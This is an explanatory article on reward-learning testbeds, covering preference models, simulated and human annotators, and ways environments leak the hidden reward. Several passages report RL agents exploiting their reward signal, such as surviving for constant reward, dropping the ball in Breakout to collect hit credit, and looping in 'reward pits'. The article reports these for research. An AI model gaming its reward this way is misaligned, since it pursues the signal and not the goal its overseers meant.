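# What makes a good test environment for reward learning, and should its true reward match human preferences?

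## What is a reward-learning testbed, and what is its known reward for?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program on a goal inferred from human feedback. Older methods need a goal that a programmer has written as a formula. A reward-learning testbed is an environment, usually a video game or a simulated robot, in which researchers try reward-learning methods. Most testbeds do have a formula for the goal, even though these methods don't need one. Researchers hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to measure how well the learner did.

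In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the picture on a video game's screen, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a number, the reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the reward is +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

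An episode is a complete run. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions in a run, and a clip (many papers say "segment") is a short stretch of a trajectory. The return of a clip or trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

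All this assumes that somebody can write the reward function, but for many tasks nobody can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour the person didn't want. A person could reward each step directly, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch. The solution is to have people judge a small sample of the behaviour and train a second program to predict their judgements of the rest.

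### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the software cuts pairs of clips out of the resulting trajectories.
2. An annotator watches each pair and records a preference label: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, or they are equal. Annotators can also answer that they cannot compare the two, and the software then throws the pair away.
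3. The software fits a reward model to the labels collected so far. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes in an observation, sometimes with the action, and puts out a number.
4. The agent trains on those numbers in place of the missing reward. Its behaviour changes, and the loop starts again with new clips.

Fitting the model takes some explaining, because the labels compare whole clips while the model has to rate single steps. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over clip A. The model then assumes that an annotator prefers A to B with probability

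P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose clip A has a return of 3 and clip B has a return of 2. Exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 2 is about 7.4, so the probability of preferring A is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the returns. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

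The software fits the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's answer. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the annotator preferred A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the annotator preferred B. A tie counts as half of each answer, which gives a loss of 0.81 here. The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two predicted returns are equal. Lowering the total loss pushes predicted rewards up in the clips that annotators preferred and down in the others. The labels don't mark which moment in a clip earned the preference, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping comparisons.

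People also make mistakes, even on obvious pairs. When two predicted returns differ by 10, the plain formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.00005, so a single mistake would produce a large loss and distort the network. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) later did in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which changes the example's 0.73 to 0.71 and never falls below 0.05.

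Because only differences in return matter, the labels don't determine the zero point of the learned reward. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. The scale is also arbitrary in practice, since both teams rescale the model's output to a fixed spread before the agent trains on it. A learned reward of 0.4 at a given step therefore has no meaning by itself.

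The loop repeats because a better agent reaches situations that the earlier clips never showed, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Some newer work drops the repetition. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, obtain labels on a few pairs from it, fit the reward model, replace every reward in the dataset with the model's predictions, and only then train the agent.

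### Hiding a reward that already exists

It is hard to tell whether any of this worked in the scrambled-egg case, because somebody has to watch the robot and give an opinion. Christiano and colleagues describe when a number can replace that opinion. Suppose the annotator's preferences follow from some reward function r, meaning that the annotator prefers one clip to another whenever the first clip's rewards under r add up to more. An agent that has learned the preferences well should then collect a high return under r, and anyone who knows r can compute that return. In a testbed, r is known, so the agent can be evaluated this way. Where nobody knows r, people can only judge the finished behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues note that this is the situation in which the method would be of practical use.

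Researchers usually take an existing environment with a commonly used reward function, hide its reward from the agent, and train the agent from feedback instead. They then run the trained agent and add up the hidden reward it earns. Most also train another agent directly on the hidden reward for comparison. This set-up is very attractive because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, reproducible evaluation is difficult without a ground-truth objective and with people in the loop.

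In this procedure the known reward can do two jobs, and it is worth keeping them apart.

One use of the known reward is to produce preference labels. A simulated annotator is a short program that adds up the hidden reward over each of two clips and marks the clip with the larger sum as better. Unlike a person, it labels clips instantly and without fatigue. The learner sees only which clip was marked better, not the sums. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard to generate preferences from a hidden reward, so long as the learning algorithm has no access to that reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) bases its benchmark on simulated annotators partly because nobody can look up a person's true reward function.

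The known reward is also used to score the finished agent. When people provide the labels, this is its only use, and the score then also depends on how well their labels match the known reward. Ibarz and colleagues identify two possible causes of a bad score with simulated labels. Either the reward model fits the labels poorly, or the agent fails to maximise the reward the model predicts. Human labels add two more possible causes. The annotators may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted something other than what the game's score counts. In the last case, an agent can learn exactly what the annotators asked for and still score badly.

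Recent work mixes the arrangements. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses crowd workers' labels for two simulated walking robots and a deliberately noisy simulated annotator for a simulated robot arm. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs of arm clips themselves, with the two clips side by side in random order. They scored all the robots' behaviour with the true reward, but only the simulated annotator used it to produce labels. The annotator can also be an AI model that takes in both images and text. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had one such model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three to five still pictures of a robot arm by how far the task had progressed, then scored the trained arm by how often it completed the task.

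### Two early experiments

Two of the papers above will serve as running examples, since their set-ups are simple and later researchers copied much of them.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 8 simulated robotics tasks, 7 Atari games | 9 Atari games |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (robotics), 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds (Atari) | 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds |
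| Labels from people | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game | 6,800 or 3,400 per game |
| Labels from the hidden reward | 350, 700 or 1,400 per robotics task, several thousand per game | 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 per game |
| Other help for the agent | none | in most runs, recorded play by an expert |

The robotics tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and include making a one-legged robot hop to the right. Their reward functions are short formulas based on distances, positions and speeds. The Atari games are console games from around 1980. They suited the purpose because they differ a good deal from one another and each has a built-in score.

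In the 2017 experiments, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the human labelling, though one of the researchers labelled two robotics tasks. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they could see in it. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours.

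Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent that starts with random moves rarely scores. Mainly because of these three, they had an expert game tester play three to nine episodes of each game as demonstrations. The agent first imitated the demonstrations and then entered the loop. With the full budget, annotators labelled 500 pairs at the start and another 6,300 over the rest of training, at a falling rate. Training lasted 50 million steps, and the 6,800 pairs cover at most 340,000 of them, less than 1%.

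A simulated annotator supplied the labels in most of these runs because human labelling would have taken so much time. Nine games, three ways of combining labels with demonstrations, four label budgets and three repeats come to 324 training runs and roughly a million labels. At 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues use to convert labels into human time, people would have needed about 1,400 hours. Human annotators supplied the labels for one of the three combinations, with the two larger budgets.

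Researchers have since replaced the learning algorithms used in both experiments, but they still follow the same procedure. Luu and colleagues label ten pairs of clips using the hidden reward, which they call common practice, and compare the resulting agents with agents trained on the true reward. For one dataset they switched to human labels, because no method had worked there with labels computed from the reward, however many they supplied. They still used the hidden reward to score the agents. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ask 60 questions about clips of 50 steps each. Their simulated annotator draws every answer at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so in the earlier example it would pick the worse clip 27% of the time. They too compare their agents with one trained on the true reward.

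### What the environment has to provide

A high score at the end of this procedure is evidence of reward learning only if the environment doesn't reveal the goal in some other way. Both early teams blacked out the on-screen score and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, since either could reveal the task without any labels. When people provide the labels, the hidden reward also has to rank behaviour roughly as they would, or an agent will score worse for doing what they asked.

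The labels must carry information, and they carry little if neither clip in most pairs earns any reward. If a program replaces the human annotator, its answers should resemble a person's, including the mistakes, because a method that works well with perfect labels may do badly with real ones. The final score should reflect the quality of the learned reward, not the agent's other strengths or weaknesses.

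Researchers also need the resources to run each experiment several times, since training on a learned reward tends to be less stable than training on the true one. This is harder to do with real annotators. Ibarz and colleagues ran each simulated experiment three times, but each experiment with human annotators only once.

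## Can an agent score well without learning the reward?

An agent can score well without learning the reward if it has other clues to the goal. Engineers built most testbeds for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent is given the reward, so they had no reason to hide other clues. These testbeds commonly reveal the goal in four ways: they reward the agent just for surviving, end the episode at a moment that indicates the goal, display the score on screen, or have only one sensible goal.

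### Rewards for staying alive

Hopper is the simulated one-legged robot that should hop to the right. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, the documentation of the standard version, its reward at each step is the sum of three parts:

- 1 point as long as the robot is "healthy", which mostly means that it hasn't fallen over
- its forward speed in metres per second
- a small deduction for forceful movements, at most 0.003

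An episode ends when the robot falls, or after 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still for the whole episode gets 1 point per step for staying healthy, or 1,000 points in total. It gets nothing for speed and loses at most 3 points. The page gives 3,800 as the threshold for a good score, so standing still scores about a quarter of that.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that an agent can pick up these points without learning anything about the goal. They were studying GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains an agent from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step of behaviour came from the expert. The agent's reward for the step is −log(1 − D), which grows as its behaviour becomes harder to tell from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the output of an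 untrained discriminator at 0.5, so the agent received −log 0.5 = log 2, or about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did.

This agent scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score. It had no demonstrations, yet it beat behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's recorded actions.

The constant reward is about 0.69 per step, so an agent that falls after 100 steps collects about 69, and one that lasts all 1,000 steps collects about 693. The agent therefore learns not to fall, and Hopper's real reward also gives 1 point for each of those 1,000 steps. Shah, an AI researcher writing in the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes the resulting robot as standing still. The total alone doesn't prove this, since a robot that moved at 1 metre per second and fell after 500 steps would also score 1,000, but the constant reward favours standing still.

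Any positive constant would favour survival in the same way as 0.69. A constant reward also works in some video games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball in play to break bricks.

### Endings that reveal the goal

A constant reward teaches Hopper to stay up only because a fall ends the episode and stops the reward. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps, all behaviour would receive the same total reward of 693.

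Designers choose these endings by hand, usually to mark success or failure, so the endings reveal a lot about the reward. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning and imitation learning, gives two examples. In CartPole, the episode ends when a balanced pole falls, so the agent should make episodes long. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a mountain, so the agent should make episodes short. A reward-learning method can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

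Some algorithms can score well without learning whether the reward favors long or short episodes. Many implementations assign a value of zero to everything after an episode ends, so the agent will prolong the episode if its learned rewards are mostly positive and end it as soon as it can if they are mostly negative. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this termination bias with a pair of tasks called EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−.

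EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− have the same three states. From the first state the agent always moves to the second. There it can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every state gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to go back and forth between the first two states until the ten steps are up. In EarlyTerm− every state gives a reward of −1, so the best policy is to move to the third state as soon as possible.

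Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, 15 times each, with demonstrations from an optimal expert. They also ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference method, with labels computed from the true reward.

| Implementation | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL_IM (imitation library) | matches the expert | worse than random |
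| GAIL_SB (Stable Baselines library) | matches the expert | worse than random |
| GAIL_FU (Justin Fu's code) | worse than random | matches the expert |
| Preference learning | varies from random to expert | varies from random to expert |

Someone who ran only EarlyTerm+ would conclude that GAIL_IM and GAIL_SB learn well from demonstrations and that GAIL_FU is broken. Both results together show that GAIL_IM and GAIL_SB prolong episodes and GAIL_FU shortens them, whatever the expert did.

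The preference learner's results are erratic for a different reason. It compares clips of equal length, which all have the same return in these tasks, so the labels contain no information and the reward model keeps the random values it started with. In some runs, those values happened to produce expert behaviour.

Kostrikov and colleagues use a similar three-state example to show why GAIL's always-positive reward fails when the agent should finish quickly. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so a perfect discriminator gives it D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The move back earns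 0 because the expert never makes it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's route has a return of about 1.8 and the detour about 2.4, so the agent gets a higher return by taking longer.

They fix this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, which other implementations assume is zero. They tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks in which the arm should finish in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while their corrected method learned quickly.

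The correction improves the algorithm but doesn't make the environment a better test. According to the imitation library's documentation, it only lets every algorithm exploit the episode's ending equally well.

### A score on the screen

Most Atari games display the player's score, and the reward at any moment is the change in that number. A reward model that learned to read the digits could predict the labels without learning which events in the game matter. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a theoretical risk. They blanked out the score, the count of enemy ships in Beamrider, and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so the speedometer in effect displays the current reward.

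### Games with only one sensible goal

Even without these signals, a game's rules may leave an agent little to do except play well. Shah's example is Pong, in which the player either hits the ball back or loses.

Burda and colleagues tested how far an agent can get in such games with curiosity alone. Their agent has a network that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the prediction error, so it seeks out situations that it can't yet predict. They trained it on 48 Atari games without the games' rewards or any signal that an episode had ended. In 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how the software encoded the picture, it scored higher than an agent acting at random. In some games it came close to agents trained on the score.

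A curious agent, one that seeks out what it can't predict, can score well in Breakout without learning the reward. The more bricks it hits, the more complicated and harder to predict the pattern of remaining bricks becomes. Losing all its lives brings back the full wall, which it has seen many times. So it keeps the ball in play, which also scores points. When Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

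A curiosity-driven agent doesn't always outscore random play, even though that is a low standard. Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where it does badly, either because the points have little to do with exploration or because the agent explores poorly. They suspect that curiosity works in so many games because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

An arbitrary goal is much harder to guess. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, learned something like walking from curiosity, but in no particular direction, whereas the usual reward is for progress along a track. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to stay level with the other cars in Enduro, a game whose normal aim is to pass them. Neither survival nor curiosity gives an agent much reason to do that, so success is better evidence of learning from feedback than a high score in the normal game.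 Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) had the same concern in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, so they chose Minecraft, a game in which people pursue many different goals.

### Closing the leaks, and what it costs

The simplest way to keep episode endings from revealing the reward is to give every episode the same length. Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *seals User Guide*, offer versions of common robotics benchmarks with such clues removed, and the imitation library by default blocks GAIL and preference learning from training on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Fixed-length episodes slow training, because they continue after Hopper has fallen, when the remaining steps may teach the agent very little. The library's documentation allows exceptions, such as a task in which a robot hand should solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls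 over. Staying upright is a trivial part of that task, so the ending reveals little about the reward, but researchers should still disclose it.

Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and the ends of Atari games from their agents, as did Ibarz and colleagues, so each agent experienced one continuous episode. This doesn't remove the clue entirely, because the agent can still see the game restart on the screen. Burda and colleagues also hid the endings, and their curiosity-driven agents still learned to avoid dying, since death took them back to the familiar beginning.

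Hiding the endings also changes the task. Dying in the original game stops the agent from earning more points, but this disadvantage largely disappears in one continuous episode. Both teams therefore had the simulated annotator count a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong, and the reward model had to learn this penalty from the labels.

In Seaquest the penalty was too small. The player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface, because the extra time for shooting was worth more than the penalty. The agents averaged 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The penalty doesn't explain the whole gap, because the labels also didn't show how much more the divers were worth than the enemies, and the agent trained on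 the true reward had far more information. Still, Ibarz and colleagues report that the failure to surface limited the score in every version of the experiment. A researcher who didn't watch the agents play could easily have blamed the reward model.

Even covering the score can cause problems. Ibarz and colleagues blanked it out slightly differently in the expert's recordings than in the agent's own frames, and this cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. According to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, its Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most still display the score, so users have to cover it themselves.

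### Baselines without feedback

None of these changes helps with a game that has only one sensible goal. What researchers can do is measure how much of the score an agent gets without any feedback, by training further agents on rewards that contain no information about the task:

- a constant reward, once positive and once negative, since some tasks favour long episodes and others short ones
- a random reward, over many runs, because a random reward sometimes produces expert behaviour by luck, as it did in the EarlyTerm tasks
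- a curiosity reward

The useful measure is then the gain over the best of these agents. Suppose that on Hopper an expert scores 3,000 and an agent trained on a constant reward scores 1,000. An agent that scores 2,000 reaches 67% of the expert's score but covers only half the distance between the constant-reward score and the expert's, (2,000 − 1,000) / (3,000 − 1,000). An agent that scores 1,000 gets 33% on the first measure and zero on the second, so its score is no evidence that it learned anything from its feedback, though it may have.

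Information about the true reward can also leak through the researchers, which these baselines don't detect. Shah notes that researchers often tune an algorithm's settings by looking at the true reward, which a user with a new task couldn't do. The tuned method then looks better than it would be in practice.

Recent work on language models shows how much a random-reward baseline can matter. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer and reward it if it is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such training, reports an experiment in which correct rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random baseline, the whole gain would have seemed to come from rewarding correct answers, when only 7.7 points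 of it depended on the rewards being right.

The effect is smaller when the model receives its rewards as messages in the prompt, without any training. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), the real reward messages were based on the majority vote among the model's own answers. Spurious messages did consistently worse than these but still beat the baseline model. One proposed reason is that on hard questions, where the model keeps failing, any message that its answer is wrong prompts it to reconsider.

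Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards raises scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, inverted rewards that paid only for wrong answers, and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. It attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in its original training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this, tracing the gains to particular layers of the network that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that updates from random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. It also warns that the Qwen-Math models, on which much of this work relies, are very sensitive to prompt format, so the starting score used to measure gains can shift a good deal.

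The gains from random rewards also did not carry over to two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, according to Gupta and Joshi. Researchers therefore have to run the random-reward baseline on the model they are testing instead of reusing a result from another model.

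## Should the known reward rank behaviour as people would?

When people provide the labels, the labels may not fit the goal that the known reward measures. Comparing an agent with baselines that get no feedback can show that it learned something from its labels, but not whether they fit that goal.

### Why agreement helps

If the known reward ranks behaviour as people would, researchers can develop a method with simulated labels, which take no human time, then switch to human labels for a final test and score the agents trained on each kind of label on the same scale. Christiano and colleagues used this assumption to justify scoring with a known reward, and they changed some of their rewards to make it more plausible. The standard versions of their robotics tasks deduct points for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. They removed this deduction because people can't see torques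 in a video.

If the known reward doesn't rank behaviour as the annotators do, a low score may mean that the method is bad or that the annotators wanted something else. The known reward can even put two methods in the wrong order. For example, annotators may dislike seeing the character die in a game where dying doesn't reduce the score. Method A learns this dislike, and its agent stands safely still and scores 0. Method B fits the labels badly and doesn't learn it, so its agent runs into danger and picks up a few points on the way. Method B scores higher, although method A's agent did what the annotators wanted.

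Ibarz and colleagues identify four causes of a bad score: (1) a reward model that fits the labels badly, (2) an agent that fails to maximise the learned reward, (3) labelling mistakes, and (4) annotators whose goal differs from the game's. It matters which cause is responsible, because the fourth is not a fault in the method.

To check for a badly fitted reward model (cause 1), Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted rewards with real ones, using reward models that had learned from simulated labels. In most of their nine Atari games, the predictions followed the real rewards reasonably well, which rules out a bad fit in those games. Training an agent with the same algorithm on the real score helps to check whether the algorithm is too weak (cause 2). In Breakout, such an agent averaged 310 points, against 85 for the agent with the learned reward. The algorithm was therefore capable of much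 better play, though the agent trained on the real score had far more information about the reward.

To estimate the effect of cause 3, they added random mistakes to the simulated labels at several rates and retrained the agents. If agents trained on human labels do worse than those trained on simulated ones, and mistakes can't account for the gap, the likely explanation is cause 4.

### Human and simulated labels in Atari games

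Ibarz and colleagues then had contractors label the clips in otherwise identical experiments. Human labels beat simulated ones in only one game.

| Game | Human labels compared with simulated labels | Explanation given by Ibarz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | better | annotators probably gave credit for progress |
| Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Q*bert, Seaquest | similar | |
| Breakout, Pong | clearly worse | annotators valued hitting the ball over scoring |
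| Montezuma's Revenge | clearly worse | annotators punished deaths, and the game is sensitive to labelling mistakes |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze full of deadly traps. Deaths don't reduce the score, and the simulated annotator counted a penalty only when the whole game ended. The human annotators punished deaths, and the agent became passive. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an attempt to reach a treasure succeeds 10% of the time, earning 100 points, and otherwise ends in death. An attempt then adds 10 points to the score on average. If the annotators' labels create a 50-point penalty for each death, an attempt is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35, and the agent does better by staying where it is.

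In Breakout and Pong, the annotators' preference for hits sometimes even made it worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Presumably no annotator wanted that. The instructions may partly explain the preference in Breakout. The guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their contractors has an entry on Breakout that lists hitting the ball first and breaking the blocks second. If Ibarz and colleagues' contractors had the same guide, they may have been following it. But the entry on Pong covers only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from passing one's own, so the guide wouldn't explain the same preference there.

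Some disagreements did no harm. In Q*bert, the player changes the colours of tiles by hopping on them. The human labels didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a 25-step clip, while the simulated labels did. But when Ibarz and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over 1,000 steps, both reward models followed the score well. Hero showed a similar pattern. A stretch of 1,000 steps contains 40 clips, and if the errors in them are as often too high as too low, they mostly cancel. The errors from a preference for hits over points add up instead, because they all go in the same direction.

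Annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. In the simulated experiments, mistakes at these rates made little difference in most games but clearly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so causes 3 and 4 both contributed there. The two causes are hard to tell apart in a single label, because an annotator who picks the lower-scoring clip may have made a mistake or may have actually preferred it.

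The biggest weakness of this comparison is that each condition with human labels was run only once. This matters most in Breakout, where the score depends heavily on whether the agent happens to discover that it can send the ball behind the wall of bricks, so one unlucky run could explain a low score. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for why the reward models' predictions didn't match the real rewards in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. But the comparison of reward models also somewhat favours simulated labels, because Ibarz and colleagues plotted the best of three runs with simulated labels against the only run with human labels.

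The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, which used no demonstrations, also had a single run with human labels per task. In most of the seven Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Annotators made mistakes.
- Different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently.
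- Contractors worked at an uneven pace, so too many labels came from a narrow range of situations.

The agent did worse at Q*bert than in 2018. With human labels it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except in Ant, where they did clearly better. Christiano and colleagues had told the contractors to look first at whether the robot was standing upright. The standard reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

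Human labels did best in Enduro. An agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so agents learned slowly from the real score and from simulated labels. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels outscored the one Christiano and colleagues trained on the real score with an algorithm called A3C.

The human labels seem to have made up for one algorithm's poor exploration, which is useful but is little evidence that people described the goal better than the score does. The human-labelled agent only did about as well as DQN, another algorithm, does on the real score. Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQN and got 1,400 to 1,600 points in Enduro from simulated labels without demonstrations, and they list the corresponding 2017 result as 0.

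### How people judge a short clip

The Bradley–Terry model, as most researchers use it, assumes that people compare clips by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a clip starts and ends.

Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. A clip of the agent taking two steps towards the goal and a clip of it taking two steps away both have a return of −2. An annotator who only adds up rewards would call them equal, but most people would prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

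Knox and colleagues capture this with a quantity called regret. Write V(s) for the highest return that an agent can still collect from situation s, and R for the return of the clip. If chance plays no part in the task, then

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)).

Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, so V(start) = −5. The agent that approaches the goal ends up three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other agent ends up seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Lower regret is better, and a clip of perfect play always has a regret of 0.

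Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people who knew the reward. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a smaller amount that depended on the road. They practised on several maps, compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each, and answered questions about the rules. The researchers dropped anyone who scored poorly on the questions or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

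Guessing at random gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on such labels, compared with 0.62 for predictions from summed reward and 0.57 for predictions from regret. The improvement is modest, as these losses correspond to giving the participants' actual answers a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. The participants knew exactly what every move was worth, so a misunderstanding of the goal is unlikely to explain the gap.

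Judging clips by regret doesn't have to change the goal. If a complete run is cut into consecutive clips, their regrets add up to V at the start of the run minus the return of the whole run. This is because each clip's V(end) cancels the next clip's V(start), and V is 0 once the run is over. So among runs that start in the same place, the one with the lowest total regret also has the highest return.

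This also helps explain why annotators' reward shaping worked in Enduro and failed in Breakout. Credit for progress is harmless if the agent loses as much reward for falling back as it earns for catching up, because it then can't gain by going back and forth. No such penalty offsets the credit for hitting a ball, so the agent can collect it again after every restart.

Ibarz and colleagues found a similar problem when annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This shaping created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. They had expected the shaping to help in games that need a lot of exploration.

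### Three kinds of agreement

People and a known reward can agree about some things and disagree about others:

- **The goal.** They agree on which behaviour is best. Without this, an agent that does exactly what people want can still get a low score.
- **Whole trajectories.** They rank complete runs in the same order, including mediocre ones. This matters when researchers compare imperfect agents, which is most of the time.
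- **Short clips.** They rank clips of a second or two in the same order. Human and simulated labels are interchangeable one for one only if this holds.

People and the known reward often disagree about clips even when the goal is clear. Knox and colleagues found this, and *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports it in robot control. When Kim, Park and colleagues labelled clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, they considered which way it was heading, but their simulated annotator did not. They warn that tests with simulated labels can mislead, and they call for a benchmark designed for learning from preferences.

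Yet requiring agreement on every clip would be too strict. In Enduro, the simulated annotator preferred one of two nearly identical clips when their scores differed by a single point, where a person would probably have called them equal. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model never learned these tiny differences, and its loss stayed more than four times the lowest possible value. But it did learn to penalise crashes, and the agent played well. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that agents controlling a simulated walking robot could perform similarly even when human and simulated labels did not closely agree.

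In Breakout and Pong, disagreement about clips did matter. The annotators presumably wanted the agent to win, which the score also rewards, so the goal was probably not in dispute. But the reward model was trained only on their labels, and many small preferences for hits added up to a different goal. Agreement on whole trajectories therefore seems the most useful requirement for a testbed. Differences over clips are tolerable if they cancel over a run.

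Even a perfect ranking of trajectories may not be enough to identify the best behaviour when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble and get a positive reward half the time and −10 the other half. An annotator who always prefers the higher reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether a win gives 9 or 11. But the gamble loses half a point on average if a win gives 9 and gains half a point if it gives 11, so the agent should play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, even though the labels are identical. If the annotator instead sometimes prefers the lower reward, with a probability that depends on the size of the difference, the labels do contain the missing information.

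### The case against requiring agreement

One objection is that researchers can tell annotators the goal. People don't need to share a goal instinctively if they can apply a description of it. Christiano and colleagues trained robots towards some unusual goals by labelling clips themselves, so they knew what they wanted. They taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and the Half-Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg with 800, each in under an hour of labelling.

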